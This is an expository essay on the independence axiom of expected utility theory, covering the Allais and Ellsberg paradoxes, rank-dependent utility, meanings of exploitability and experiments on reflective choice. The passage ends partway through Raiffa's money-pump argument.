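# The Independence Axiom, Exploitability and Reflectively Stable Agents

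## The independence axiom and what it means to be exploited

The independence axiom says that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it still prefers the first when both are mixed with the same third gamble at the same odds. Together with three other conditions, the axiom implies that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility. This means it acts as if it assigned a number to every outcome and chose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the result in 1944, and much of modern decision theory is based on it.

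Many people make choices that violate the axiom, most famously in the economist Maurice Allais's paradox from the early 1950s, and they do not seem foolish for it. Defenders of the axiom usually reply that someone could exploit an agent with such preferences, but this claim has been disputed for decades. The debate now also covers whether an agent free to rewrite its own decision rule might keep one that violates the axiom. Both questions depend on how terms are defined, including "exploit", which can mean at least four things.

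### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A coin toss that pays $5M on heads and nothing on tails is a lottery, and so is $1M for certain, which puts all the probability on one outcome. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses "outcome" to mean a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, not just money. If an agent would feel worse about winning nothing after turning down a sure million, that disappointment is part of the outcome.

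Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. For two lotteries X and Z and a probability p, the mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives the agent X with probability p and Z otherwise. The mixture is also a lottery over the same outcomes. To find the overall probability of an outcome, as the History of Economic Thought Website explains, one multiplies the probabilities along each branch that leads to it and adds the results. If X is the coin toss above and Z is $1M for certain, their even mixture gives $5M with probability 1/4, $1M with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/4. The theory assumes reduction, which means that the agent values this two-stage lottery exactly as it would value a single draw with the same final probabilities.

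The axioms come in several versions, including stronger and weaker forms of independence. The versions below follow Gustafsson (2020), *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent holds at least one to be as good as the other. Someone who cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, and does not count them equal either, breaks this axiom.
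- Transitivity: if the agent holds X to be at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it holds X to be at least as good as Z. A traveller who puts Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam must not put Amsterdam above Cardiff.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z. Someone who likes two candy bars better than one, and one better than sudden death, but would accept no chance of death at all for the second bar, breaks it.
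- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for every lottery Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. A traveller who would like extra spending money on a trip to Freedonia should also want it added to the Freedonia side of a coin toss between Freedonia and Sylvania.

Continuity also has critics, but the refusal in the candy example is harder to follow consistently than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that people who would never gamble their lives for $10 will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

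The Freedonia example makes independence look slightly more harmless than it is. The two trips are sure outcomes, so the extra money improves one branch of the coin toss, and any agent that respects dominance will want it. Respecting dominance means never preferring one lottery to another if it gives no better chance of reaching any level of prize. The axiom requires more than this only when X or Y is itself a gamble. In those cases, an agent can have complete and transitive preferences and respect dominance, but still violate independence. We call such an agent a violator.

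The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility

EU(X) = Σ X(o) · u(o),

where X(o) is the probability that X yields outcome o and the sum runs over all outcomes. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. The agent need not do any arithmetic. In the words of a lecture text from MIT OpenCourseWare, the decision maker "acts as if he wants to maximize the expected value of u". The mathematics is secure: Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. The quarrel is over whether a rational agent has to satisfy the axioms in the first place.

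### Where the linearity comes from

The proof measures every outcome against two fixed ones, the best and the worst. A complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of outcomes has both, and Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* starts its construction of u from them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's travel example, Cardiff is the best destination, Amsterdam is the worst, and Bangkok lies between them. The agent chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that leads to Cardiff or Amsterdam. It takes the lottery when Cardiff is nearly sure, and Bangkok when Amsterdam is nearly sure. The axioms guarantee one probability of Cardiff in between at which the agent is indifferent. If that probability is 3/4, we set u(Amsterdam) = 0, u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

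The agent might also face a larger lottery, with a 1/5 chance of Amsterdam, a 2/5 chance of Bangkok and a 2/5 chance of Cardiff. It is indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery that gives Cardiff with probability 3/4. By independence (in the form that applies to indifference, which follows from the four axioms), it is therefore indifferent to replacing Bangkok with that lottery inside the larger one. Without the axiom this step fails, because an agent might be indifferent between the two on their own and still care which one is part of a larger lottery.

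After the substitution only Cardiff and Amsterdam remain, and by reduction the total chance of Cardiff is 2/5 × 3/4 + 2/5 = 7/10. The same procedure turns any lottery X into a lottery between the best and the worst outcome, where the best has probability Σ X(o) · u(o), the expected utility of X. By independence again, the agent prefers whichever of two such lotteries has the higher chance of the best outcome, so it ranks the original lotteries by expected utility.

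Writing V for the value of a lottery, the result is that

V(pX + (1 − p)Z) = pV(X) + (1 − p)V(Z).

For an agent of this kind, value is linear in probability. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worst outcome to the best is worth the same to the agent whether the chance of the best rises from 0 to 1 per cent or from 99 to 100 per cent.

An agent whose preferences violate independence can still rank lotteries with a numerical function. If its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous in a strong enough sense, then by a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu there is a function V that is higher for one lottery than for another exactly when the agent prefers the first. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes this result. Without independence, however, V is not guaranteed to be an expectation.

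A small example shows what V may look like instead. Let an agent give $0, $1M and $5M the utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let it square the probability of reaching at least each level before adding up:

V(X) = (chance of at least $1M)² + (chance of $5M)².

We call this agent the Allais agent because its choices reproduce Allais's pattern. When the alternative is nothing, it values raising the chance of $5M from 99 to 100 per cent about 200 times as highly as raising it from 0 to 1 per cent. Given a choice between $1M for certain, which has value 1, and a 3/4 chance of $5M, which has value 2 × (3/4)² = 1.125, it takes the gamble. If both options are then mixed with $1M at even odds, the first is still $1M for certain, but the gamble becomes a 3/8 chance of $5M, a 1/2 chance of $1M and a 1/8 chance of nothing. The gamble's value is now (7/8)² + (3/8)², about 0.91, so the agent prefers the sure million.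 This reversal violates independence, although the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and respect dominance.

### Two senses of "utility"

Economists use the word utility in two senses. One is ordinal utility, which records only the order in which an agent ranks sure outcomes. Any numbers that preserve the order represent it equally well, so averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with two pairs of outcomes, whose ordinal utilities are 2 and 4 in one pair and 0 and 5 in the other. At even odds, the averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the outcomes but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second pair now has the higher average.

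Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility comes from preferences over lotteries, by the calibration just described. The scale can be changed, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the relative distances between utilities must stay the same. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, then Bangkok has to get 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. These distances describe which gambles the agent would accept, and reading them as amounts of satisfaction takes a further assumption. *On The Independence Axiom* warns against taking "A rational agent maximises expected utility" to mean that the agent averages how good each outcome would feel to it. That would be a separate argument for the theory, and it is not part of the theorem.

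The distinction also shows that an agent can be cautious without violating independence. An agent may take $1M for certain over an even chance of $3M because its u rises less steeply at higher sums, which economists call risk aversion. The Allais agent is cautious because it squares probabilities. Its u places $1M exactly halfway between $0 and $5M, so without the squaring it would be indifferent between $1M and a 50 per cent chance of $5M. With the squaring, it is indifferent only when the chance is about 71 per cent.

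### Trees, plans and choosers

The axioms govern one-time choices, but exploitation happens over time, so arguments about it use decision trees, which are diagrams of problems that unfold in stages. The agent picks the branch at a choice node, and chance determines it at a chance node. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node that the agent can still reach. The standard example is Ulysses, who is sailing home to Ithaca past an island of sirens whose song makes every listener want to stay.

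```
(1) Ulysses chooses
 |-- has the crew tie him up ---> reaches Ithaca, humiliated
 |-- sails free
      |
     (2) Ulysses chooses, having heard the song
      |-- stays ----------------> lives with the sirens
      |-- sails on -------------> reaches Ithaca, his pride intact
```

At the first node, his favorite plan is to sail free and then sail on. His second choice is the mast, and his last is life on the island. A naive chooser starts on his favorite plan and ignores that his preferences will change, so he sails free, hears the song and stays. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last node (backward induction), predicts that he would stay, and picks the mast. A resolute chooser adopts his favorite plan and sticks to it at the second node. Naive choice differs from what Gustafsson calls myopic choice, in which the agent doesn't plan and treats each decision as the only one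 it will ever face.

An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. Its choices are separable if what it does at a node depends only on what can still happen from there. The economist Peter Hammond calls this property "consequentialism", a usage unrelated to the ethical doctrine of that name.

Ulysses is an imperfect model for the violator because the song changes what he wants. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes resolute choice as inapplicable to him. A violator can want to abandon its plan even when its preferences stay fixed. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the Allais agent simply receives $1M (tails) or may choose between $1M and a 3/4 chance of $5M (heads). Before the toss, it compares whole plans and, by the figures above, prefers to take the million either way, 1 against 0.91. After heads, if it considers only the outcomes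 still possible, it compares 1 with 1.125 and wants to gamble. It therefore cannot both carry out its original plan and choose separably in this tree.

### Four meanings of "exploitable"

The oldest story of exploitation involves an agent that has intransitive preferences. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published it in 1955, and Gustafsson retells it. A professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. He holds the contract for the full professorship. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, first to the assistant contract, then to the associate contract, then back to the full one. The professor gladly accepts every trade and ends up with his original contract, $60 poorer. Being exploitable in this sense means losing money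 through a series of accepted trades.

The trick works only if he doesn't look ahead. If he had known about all three offers, he would have seen that the second swap leads to the third. He would have bought the assistant contract, refused the rest and ended up with something he prefers to what he started with, even after the fee.

Foresight does not protect him from every set of offers. Suppose the dean announces a sequence of three offers, with the same structure as a case Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. The professor can pay $20 now to keep the full professorship and end the sequence. If he declines, the dean will offer him the associate contract, and if he declines that too, the assistant one. If he declines all three, he keeps the full professorship for free. The professor reasons backwards. He would accept the assistant contract at the last offer, so he would take the associate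 contract at the second to avoid that outcome. The first offer is therefore a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate contract, and he pays. He has made only one trade and has not cycled through the contracts, but he has paid $20 for a contract he could have kept for free by declining all three offers.

On Gustafsson's definition, which is the standard one, an agent is money-pumped if it knows the whole decision problem from the start and still pays to keep something that refusing to pay would not have cost it. The definition requires this knowledge because someone who loses to a better-informed trader may simply have lacked information, and such a loss doesn't show a fault in their preferences or reasoning. The payment can be of any size and need not be money, as long as the agent ends up worse off in some respect it cares about and no better off in any other.

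A third meaning of being exploited does not require an exploiter. An agent follows a dominated plan if another available plan would have given it a better outcome in every state of the world. A money-pumped agent always does this, since it could have refused every offer and kept the payment. But an agent may also follow a dominated plan without anyone profiting from it. Ulysses at the mast, for example, gets home humiliated when another plan would have brought him home with his pride intact. Whether his plan is dominated depends on whether the better one was available to him. Gustafsson (2020) calls a plan available at a node if the agent can intentionally follow it from there. Ulysses may not be able to follow the better plan intentionally, because he knows that he will give in to the sirens.

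Gustafsson distinguishes exploitation from merely following a plan that one likes less than another. In one case from his book, an agent with cyclic preferences pays for whichever of three goods it ends up with, although it could have had that good for nothing. To collect the payment, the would-be exploiter may have to give up a different good from the one the agent started with. So the agent has wasted something, but the exploiter isn't guaranteed to get something for nothing.

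The last meaning is forgoing a sure gain. An agent that turns down a free $10 loses nothing it had, but it has followed a dominated plan, because accepting would have left it $10 better off in every state. Judged by final outcomes, this is the same mistake as starting with the $10 and giving it away. The two cases differ in where the agent starts and in whether anyone else gets the money.

These meanings are easy to confuse. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that a sophisticated chooser is safe from money pumps even if it violates independence, because it never forms a plan that it will later abandon. Elliott Thornley replied in the comments that such an agent sometimes settles for a dominated plan, which counts as being money-pumped on the usual definition. The post's author agreed and added a note distinguishing exploitation through a sequence of accepted trades from ending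 up with a dominated plan.

Independence adds a further complication because the agent starts with a lottery. Someone who buys a raffle ticket and wins nothing has lost money but hasn't been exploited, since the ticket might have won. To money-pump an agent that violates independence, an exploiter has to arrange the offers so that, however the lottery turns out, the agent ends up with the prize it would have had by refusing every offer, minus the payment.

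## Early counterexamples and theories without the axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms in 1944, although their proof needs it. They grouped lotteries into sets, with an agent indifferent between all the lotteries in a set, then treated each set as a single object and formed mixtures of these objects. This assumes that replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one never changes the mixture's value, which is the independence axiom for indifference. The economist Edmond Malinvaud pointed out the hidden assumption in 1952. By then others had stated the condition explicitly. Gustafsson traces one version to a 1949 text by Herman Rubin, and the economists Jacob Marschak and Paul Samuelson discussed their own versions in print over the next few years.

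Samuelson at first rejected the axiom. He later defended it by contrasting lotteries with ordinary goods. The value of a good often depends on what comes with it, as a left shoe is worth little without the right one. The prizes of a lottery never come together, because a coin can't land both heads and tails. What the agent would win on tails should therefore not affect how it compares two prizes for heads. Allais disagreed, because the agent chooses the whole distribution before the coin lands. He thought a reasonable person could care about features of that distribution, such as the spread of the prizes and the chance of ending up with the worst one.

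### The Allais problem

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the main advocates of expected utility, to make choices of the following kind. Savage's answers violated his own theory. Allais published the problem in 1953, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. In the dollar version that Gustafsson uses, a person chooses first between Gambles 1 and 2 and then between Gambles 3 and 4.

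| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. In the first pair they take the certain million, because even a 1 per cent risk of winning nothing seems too high. In the second pair they will probably win nothing either way, so they give up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large.

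No utility function produces both choices. If an expected-utility maximiser prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

u($1M) > 0.10 · u($5M) + 0.89 · u($1M) + 0.01 · u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 · u($1M) from both sides gives

0.11 · u($1M) > 0.10 · u($5M) + 0.01 · u($0).

If it prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10 · u($5M) + 0.90 · u($0) > 0.11 · u($1M) + 0.89 · u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 · u($0) gives

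0.10 · u($5M) + 0.01 · u($0) > 0.11 · u($1M).

The two results contradict each other whatever values u takes. Making the agent more averse to risk or more afraid of poverty does not remove the contradiction, because this would only change the three utilities.

Let A be $1M for certain, and let B be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Gamble 1 gives A with probability 11 per cent and $1M otherwise, and Gamble 2 gives B with probability 11 per cent and $1M otherwise. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same two mixtures with nothing in place of the $1M. By independence, an agent that prefers A to B should prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, and an agent that prefers B to A should prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 1. Someone with Allais's pattern therefore violates the axiom whichever of A and B they prefer. Gustafsson points out that someone with the pattern who is indifferent between A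 and B does not violate the axiom as stated for strict preferences. Such a person does violate the version for indifference, and so cannot satisfy all four axioms.

### The Ellsberg problem

The economist Daniel Ellsberg attacked a different part of the theory in 1961. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, whereas Savage's 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's choices among bets on uncertain events. Its counterpart to independence is the postulate P2, under which the choice between two bets that pay the same in some event does not depend on what that common payment is. Economists usually call P2 the sure-thing principle, but Baccelli and Hartmann note in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage introduced the name for a broader, informal idea about dominance, which he used to motivate both P2 and his next postulate, P3.

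Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Gamble 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, each time choosing the gamble with the known chance of winning (1/3 for Gamble 1 and 2/3 for Gamble 4). But the gambles in each pair pay differently only if the ball is red or black. If it is yellow, both gambles in the first pair pay nothing and both in the second pay $100. So by P2, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

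The contradiction here concerns probabilities. Suppose the person thinks black has probability b, so yellow has probability 2/3 − b. If they prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, b must be less than 1/3. If they prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, 2/3 must be greater than 1/3 + (2/3 − b), so b must be greater than 1/3, and no value of b fits both choices.

*Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* groups Ellsberg with William Fellner and Cedric Smith, two other critics of the early 1960s who supported the new subjective approach to probability but could not understand why Savage insisted on such a strict version of it. Pointing to missing information cannot settle the dispute with Allais, because the agent in his problem knows every probability.

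### Rank-dependent utility and the Allais agent

Letting an agent distort probabilities, as one might to fit the Allais pattern, can make it prefer a lottery that is plainly worse. Such an agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by some function w of its probability, instead of by the probability itself, and adds up the results. Suppose it squares probabilities and gives $1M a utility of 1, so that it values $1M for certain at 1. If we replace the sure million with even chances of $1M and of $1M plus one dollar, the agent squares each 1/2 separately and values the new lottery at about 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, although this lottery never pays less than $1M and sometimes pays more.

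The economist John Quiggin published a solution in 1982. He applied the distortion to the probability of falling on one side of a given level, where the earlier approach had applied it to the probability of each single outcome. Later authors call the approach rank-dependent utility. In the notation now common, if the outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the value of a lottery X is

V(X) = u(x₁) + Σ w(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

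where the sum runs from i = 2 to n, P(X ≥ xᵢ) is the probability that X gives xᵢ or something better, and w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome, which it is sure to reach, and then adds the gain from each further step, weighted by the distorted chance of getting at least that far. Raising any of these chances raises V, so the agent respects dominance. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

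The Allais agent is the case w(p) = p², with utilities 0, 1 and 2 as before. There is another way to think of it. The chance that two independent draws from a lottery both reach a given level is the square of the chance that one draw does. So the Allais agent values a lottery at the expected utility of the worse of two draws from it. Applied to the four gambles, the formula gives:

- Gamble 1: 1² + 0² = 1
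- Gamble 2: 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- Gamble 3: 0.11² + 0² = 0.0121
- Gamble 4: 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02

The agent prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Allais's respondents did. An expected-utility maximiser with the same u would value Gambles 1 to 4 at 1, 1.09, 0.11 and 0.20, so it would choose Gamble 2 over Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.

The preference reverses because losing one percentage point of probability matters more in the first pair than in the second. Moving from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 lowers the agent's chance of winning anything from 100 to 99 per cent, which reduces the gamble's value by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. Moving from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 lowers that chance from 11 to 10 per cent, which reduces the value by only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. Each move also gives the agent a 10 per cent chance of winning $5M instead of $1M, which adds 0.01.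 This gain is smaller than the first loss but almost five times the second.

The Allais agent values A, the sure million, at 1 and B at 2 × (10/11)², about 1.65, so it prefers B. Mixing both with nothing preserves this preference, and the agent picks Gamble 4. Mixing both with $1M reverses it, which violates the axiom. Mixing two lotteries over these prizes with nothing in the same proportion never changes their order, because receiving a lottery only with probability p multiplies every chance of winning by p and the lottery's value by p². The agent therefore does not show the common ratio effect, a second pattern that Allais described, in which people prefer a sure prize to a likely larger one but switch to the larger prize when both chances shrink by the same factor. A rank-dependent theory needs a different w to capture this effect. Squaring also makes the agent cautious at every probability,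 whereas many people also overweight small chances of a big prize, as buyers of lottery tickets seem to do.

### Other theories, and what they were for

Betweenness theories, which Chew Soo Hong, Eddie Dekel and others developed in the 1980s, replace independence with the weaker condition that if an agent prefers X to Y, every mixture of the two ranks between them. Such an agent never wants to toss a coin between two options when it strictly prefers one, but it can still show the Allais pattern, because the rate at which it trades one probability against another may differ between good and bad lotteries. The Allais agent violates betweenness because, by the figures in the previous section, it ranks the even mixture of $1M and a 3/4 chance of $5M below both.

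In 1991, Chew, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal set out quadratic theories, which replace the linear formula with a sum over every pair of outcomes. Each term is a number assigned to the pair, multiplied by the probabilities of both outcomes. The Allais agent is an example, and its number for each pair is the lower of the two utilities.

Some of these theories describe what people do, and others are meant to say what a rational person may do. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered prospect theory in 1979 only as a description, and continued to treat expected utility as the norm; their revised version of 1992 uses rank-dependent weights. Quiggin and most of the economists who worked on betweenness and quadratic theories also mainly wanted models that fit observed behaviour. From the mid-1960s onwards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*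 recounts, psychologists and economists produced a stream of experimental results that expected utility could not explain. Allais, by contrast, was writing about the rational man, a phrase he used in the title of his 1953 paper. Among recent philosophers, Gustafsson names Lara Buchak and Richard Bradley, whose theories are meant to allow the pattern as rational. Buchak defends hers, a rank-dependent formula, as a norm.

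### How common the violations are

The Allais pattern depends on how experimenters set up the choice. In a 2022 review of earlier experiments, the economists Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko called it fragile. It appears most reliably with large imaginary prizes, and with some other prizes and odds the opposite pair of choices is more common. Those opposite choices also violate independence, so the findings count against any theory that predicts only the Allais pattern but do little to support expected utility theory.

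*Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) reports an experiment in which humans and monkeys faced choices with matching payoff structures. Both species violated the axiom over a broad range of reward probabilities, not just with Allais's numbers. Some humans' deviations correlated with the monkeys'. In other cases the species differed, partly because utility was mostly concave in the humans and convex in the monkeys. Monkeys presumably have not considered the axiom and rejected it, so violating the axiom is only weak evidence that someone has a reason to.

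### Whether people keep their violations after reflection

Savage took his own answers in Paris to be a mistake. He imagined the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Ticket 1 stands for the 1 per cent column of Allais's table, tickets 2 to 11 for the 10 per cent column, and the rest for the 89 per cent column. If a ticket above 11 comes up, the choice within a pair makes no difference. If one of the first 11 comes up, both pairs offer the same choice, between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of five million. Savage decided that he wanted the sure million in that case, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

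If most people reacted like this, their first answers would be poor evidence against the axiom. In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed, more generally, that a choice is irrational for a person if that person would want to change it after hearing what is supposed to be wrong with it. On this view, whether a choice is rational is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from person to person.

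In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people an Allais problem and then showed each of them an argument against their choice. Those who had violated the axiom read a case for Savage's position, the others read a case for Allais's, and everyone chose again. Violations remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, point to two recent experiments with greater statistical power that confirmed the result.

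Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, came to a conclusion closer to Savage's. They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They presented six axioms, including independence, as simple diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. If a person selected a rule, the experimenters might then use it to make a paid choice for them. To check that people were not just agreeing with whatever they saw, the experimenters added an opposite for each axiom. The opposite of independence requires someone who prefers X to Y to prefer the mixture that contains Y. The participants then chose between actual lotteries, and whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they saw the conflict on the screen. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do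 both, or leave everything as it was.

Independence was selected by 83 per cent of people, and its opposite by only 14 per cent. But 75 per cent of those who wanted to follow independence violated it at least once. Across all six axioms, when people's lottery choices conflicted with an axiom, they changed their choices to fit it in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the axiom in 13 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations are mistakes. The result for independence is weaker, and a second experiment with 500 people online weakened it further.

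| Rule and setting | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Online participants who had selected a rule brought their choices into line with independence exactly as often as with its opposite. Nobody has a good argument for the opposite rule, so these revisions may show little more than a wish to be consistent. The participants also answered ten puzzles that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. When their choices conflicted with independence, those with below-average scores changed the choices in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. For those with above-average scores, the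 figures were 27 and 30 per cent. If careful thought led people to accept the axiom, one would expect the higher scorers to change their choices more often and drop the axiom less often.

Bayle and colleagues re-analysed these data. The original pooled figures gave more weight to people with many conflicts and to axioms tested by more of the lottery questions, so they counted each person once per rule and looked at each axiom separately. People corrected their choices significantly more often for the axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second requires someone who picks X from a menu of three lotteries to still pick X when one of the other two is removed. Despite the similar name, it differs from the independence axiom in that it does not concern mixtures. In March 2025 Bayle and colleagues tested it on 451 people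 in the United States. Participants selected it more often than its opposite (78 against 51 per cent), and those who had violated a selected rule corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations of the axiom, against 7 per cent for the opposite. The method can therefore detect mistakes that people recognise as mistakes, which makes the lack of a difference for the independence axiom more informative.

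Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting it as a norm, but also that they may not understand mixtures of lotteries well enough to notice their mistake. These explanations are quite different, because someone who cannot follow how a rule applies to a choice has not rejected the rule. The data do not show which is correct.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tried to make the reasons on both sides easier to see. They dropped the opposite rules, which they suspected had made the real axioms look better than they were, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. They showed 237 students in Bonn, in two groups, each lottery as prizes attached to tickets from 1 to 100, so that people could see what they would have won under the other option. Afterwards everyone could revise any of their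 answers, including those who had never endorsed an axiom. One of the four axioms was branch independence, which Allais's problem tests directly. It requires that if two lotteries share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it in both with another outcome should not change the preference between them.

About 40 per cent endorsed branch independence, compared with 82 per cent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, and about 40 per cent violated it at least once. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if the person rejected the axiom and kept violating it. Intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for branch independence, and made up about 70 per cent of the cases that fitted either definition across all four axioms. This is partly due to the lotteries, which Herweg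 and colleagues chose because they give people who want to avoid regret a motive to violate the axioms. Still, the drop from 82 to 40 per cent suggests that whether people "accept" an axiom depends heavily on how it is presented.

Their results for dominance give a reason to doubt that every persistent choice is rational. In one problem, the first lottery gave a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9, and the second gave the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9. The remaining tickets paid nothing. The first lottery is better by any standard that considers only prizes and probabilities, and even the Allais agent would choose it. But the tickets were arranged so that someone who chose it could win nothing and see that the other lottery would have paid €30. Just over half of the participants violated dominance at least once across two such problems, and the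 clear cases were split about evenly between mistakes and intentional violations. Either some people have good reason to accept worse odds to protect themselves from regret, or people can stand by a bad choice after reflection. Gilboa's test favours the first reading by definition. Anyone who thinks that dominance binds rational people whether or not they accept it will prefer the second, and can say the same about independence.

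### Choices in stages

All of these experiments involve single choices, although the main arguments for independence concern choices made over time. In 1998, the economists Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden used the common ratio effect to study choices made in stages. They broke independence down into several principles about such choices and gave different groups of people different versions of the same problem, with real money at stake. In one version, a chance event first determined whether a person would get to choose, and those who got through then chose between a safer and a riskier option. In another, people had to commit to an option before the chance event. A third version presented the final probabilities in a single step.

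People who committed themselves before the chance event chose differently from people who chose after it. This violates dynamic consistency, the principle linking the first two versions. The experiment did not find a corresponding failure of separability, since people who had survived the chance event chose much as if it had never taken place. Each person faced only one version, so nobody in the experiment made a plan and then abandoned it. But if the difference between the groups also holds within individuals, someone with such preferences would commit to one option before the draw, want the other one after it, and have a reason to pay for the switch.

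## The argument that violators can be exploited, 1961 to 1988

Savage defended his theory by appealing to what people would want after thinking again. To explain how a preference can be a mistake, he described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems small next to the price of the car. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Hammond (2022) retells the story in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. The man's view of the radio depends on what he is buying with it, much as the choices of a person with Allais's pattern depend on the 89 tickets that pay the same under either gamble.

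The story persuades only those who agree that the man was about to make a mistake. From 1961, defenders of the axiom looked for a case in which a violator chooses in stages and ends up worse off by its own standards.

### Raiffa's tree

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa published an early form of the argument in 1961, the year of Ellsberg's paper. In 1968 he added a step that makes the violator choose something plainly worse. Gustafsson states the later argument in a general form. In the version for the Allais gambles, a fair coin decides which pair of gambles the agent may choose from, and the gamble it prefers in each pair carries a small fee.

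```
A fair coin lands
 |-- heads: the agent chooses
 |     |-- Gamble 1, less a fee   (its choice)
 |     |-- Gamble 2
 |
 |-- tails: the agent chooses
       |-- Gamble 4, less a fee   (its choice)
       |-- Gamble 3
```

Suppose the fee lowers the utility of whatever the agent wins by 0.001. The Allais agent values Gamble 1 at 1 and Gamble 2 at 0.9901, and it values Gamble 4 at 0.02 and Gamble 3 at 0.0121. Both differences are larger than 0.001, so the agent pays the fee whichever way the coin lands.

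Before the toss, an agent that will choose in this way has a 5 per cent chance of $5M, a 50 per cent chance of $1M and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, and it pays the fee in every case. If it never paid, it would have Gamble 2 after heads and Gamble 3 after tails, which together give the same chances of the same prizes without the fee. The Allais agent values the free plan at 0.55² + 0.05² = 0.305 and the plan it follows at 0.304.

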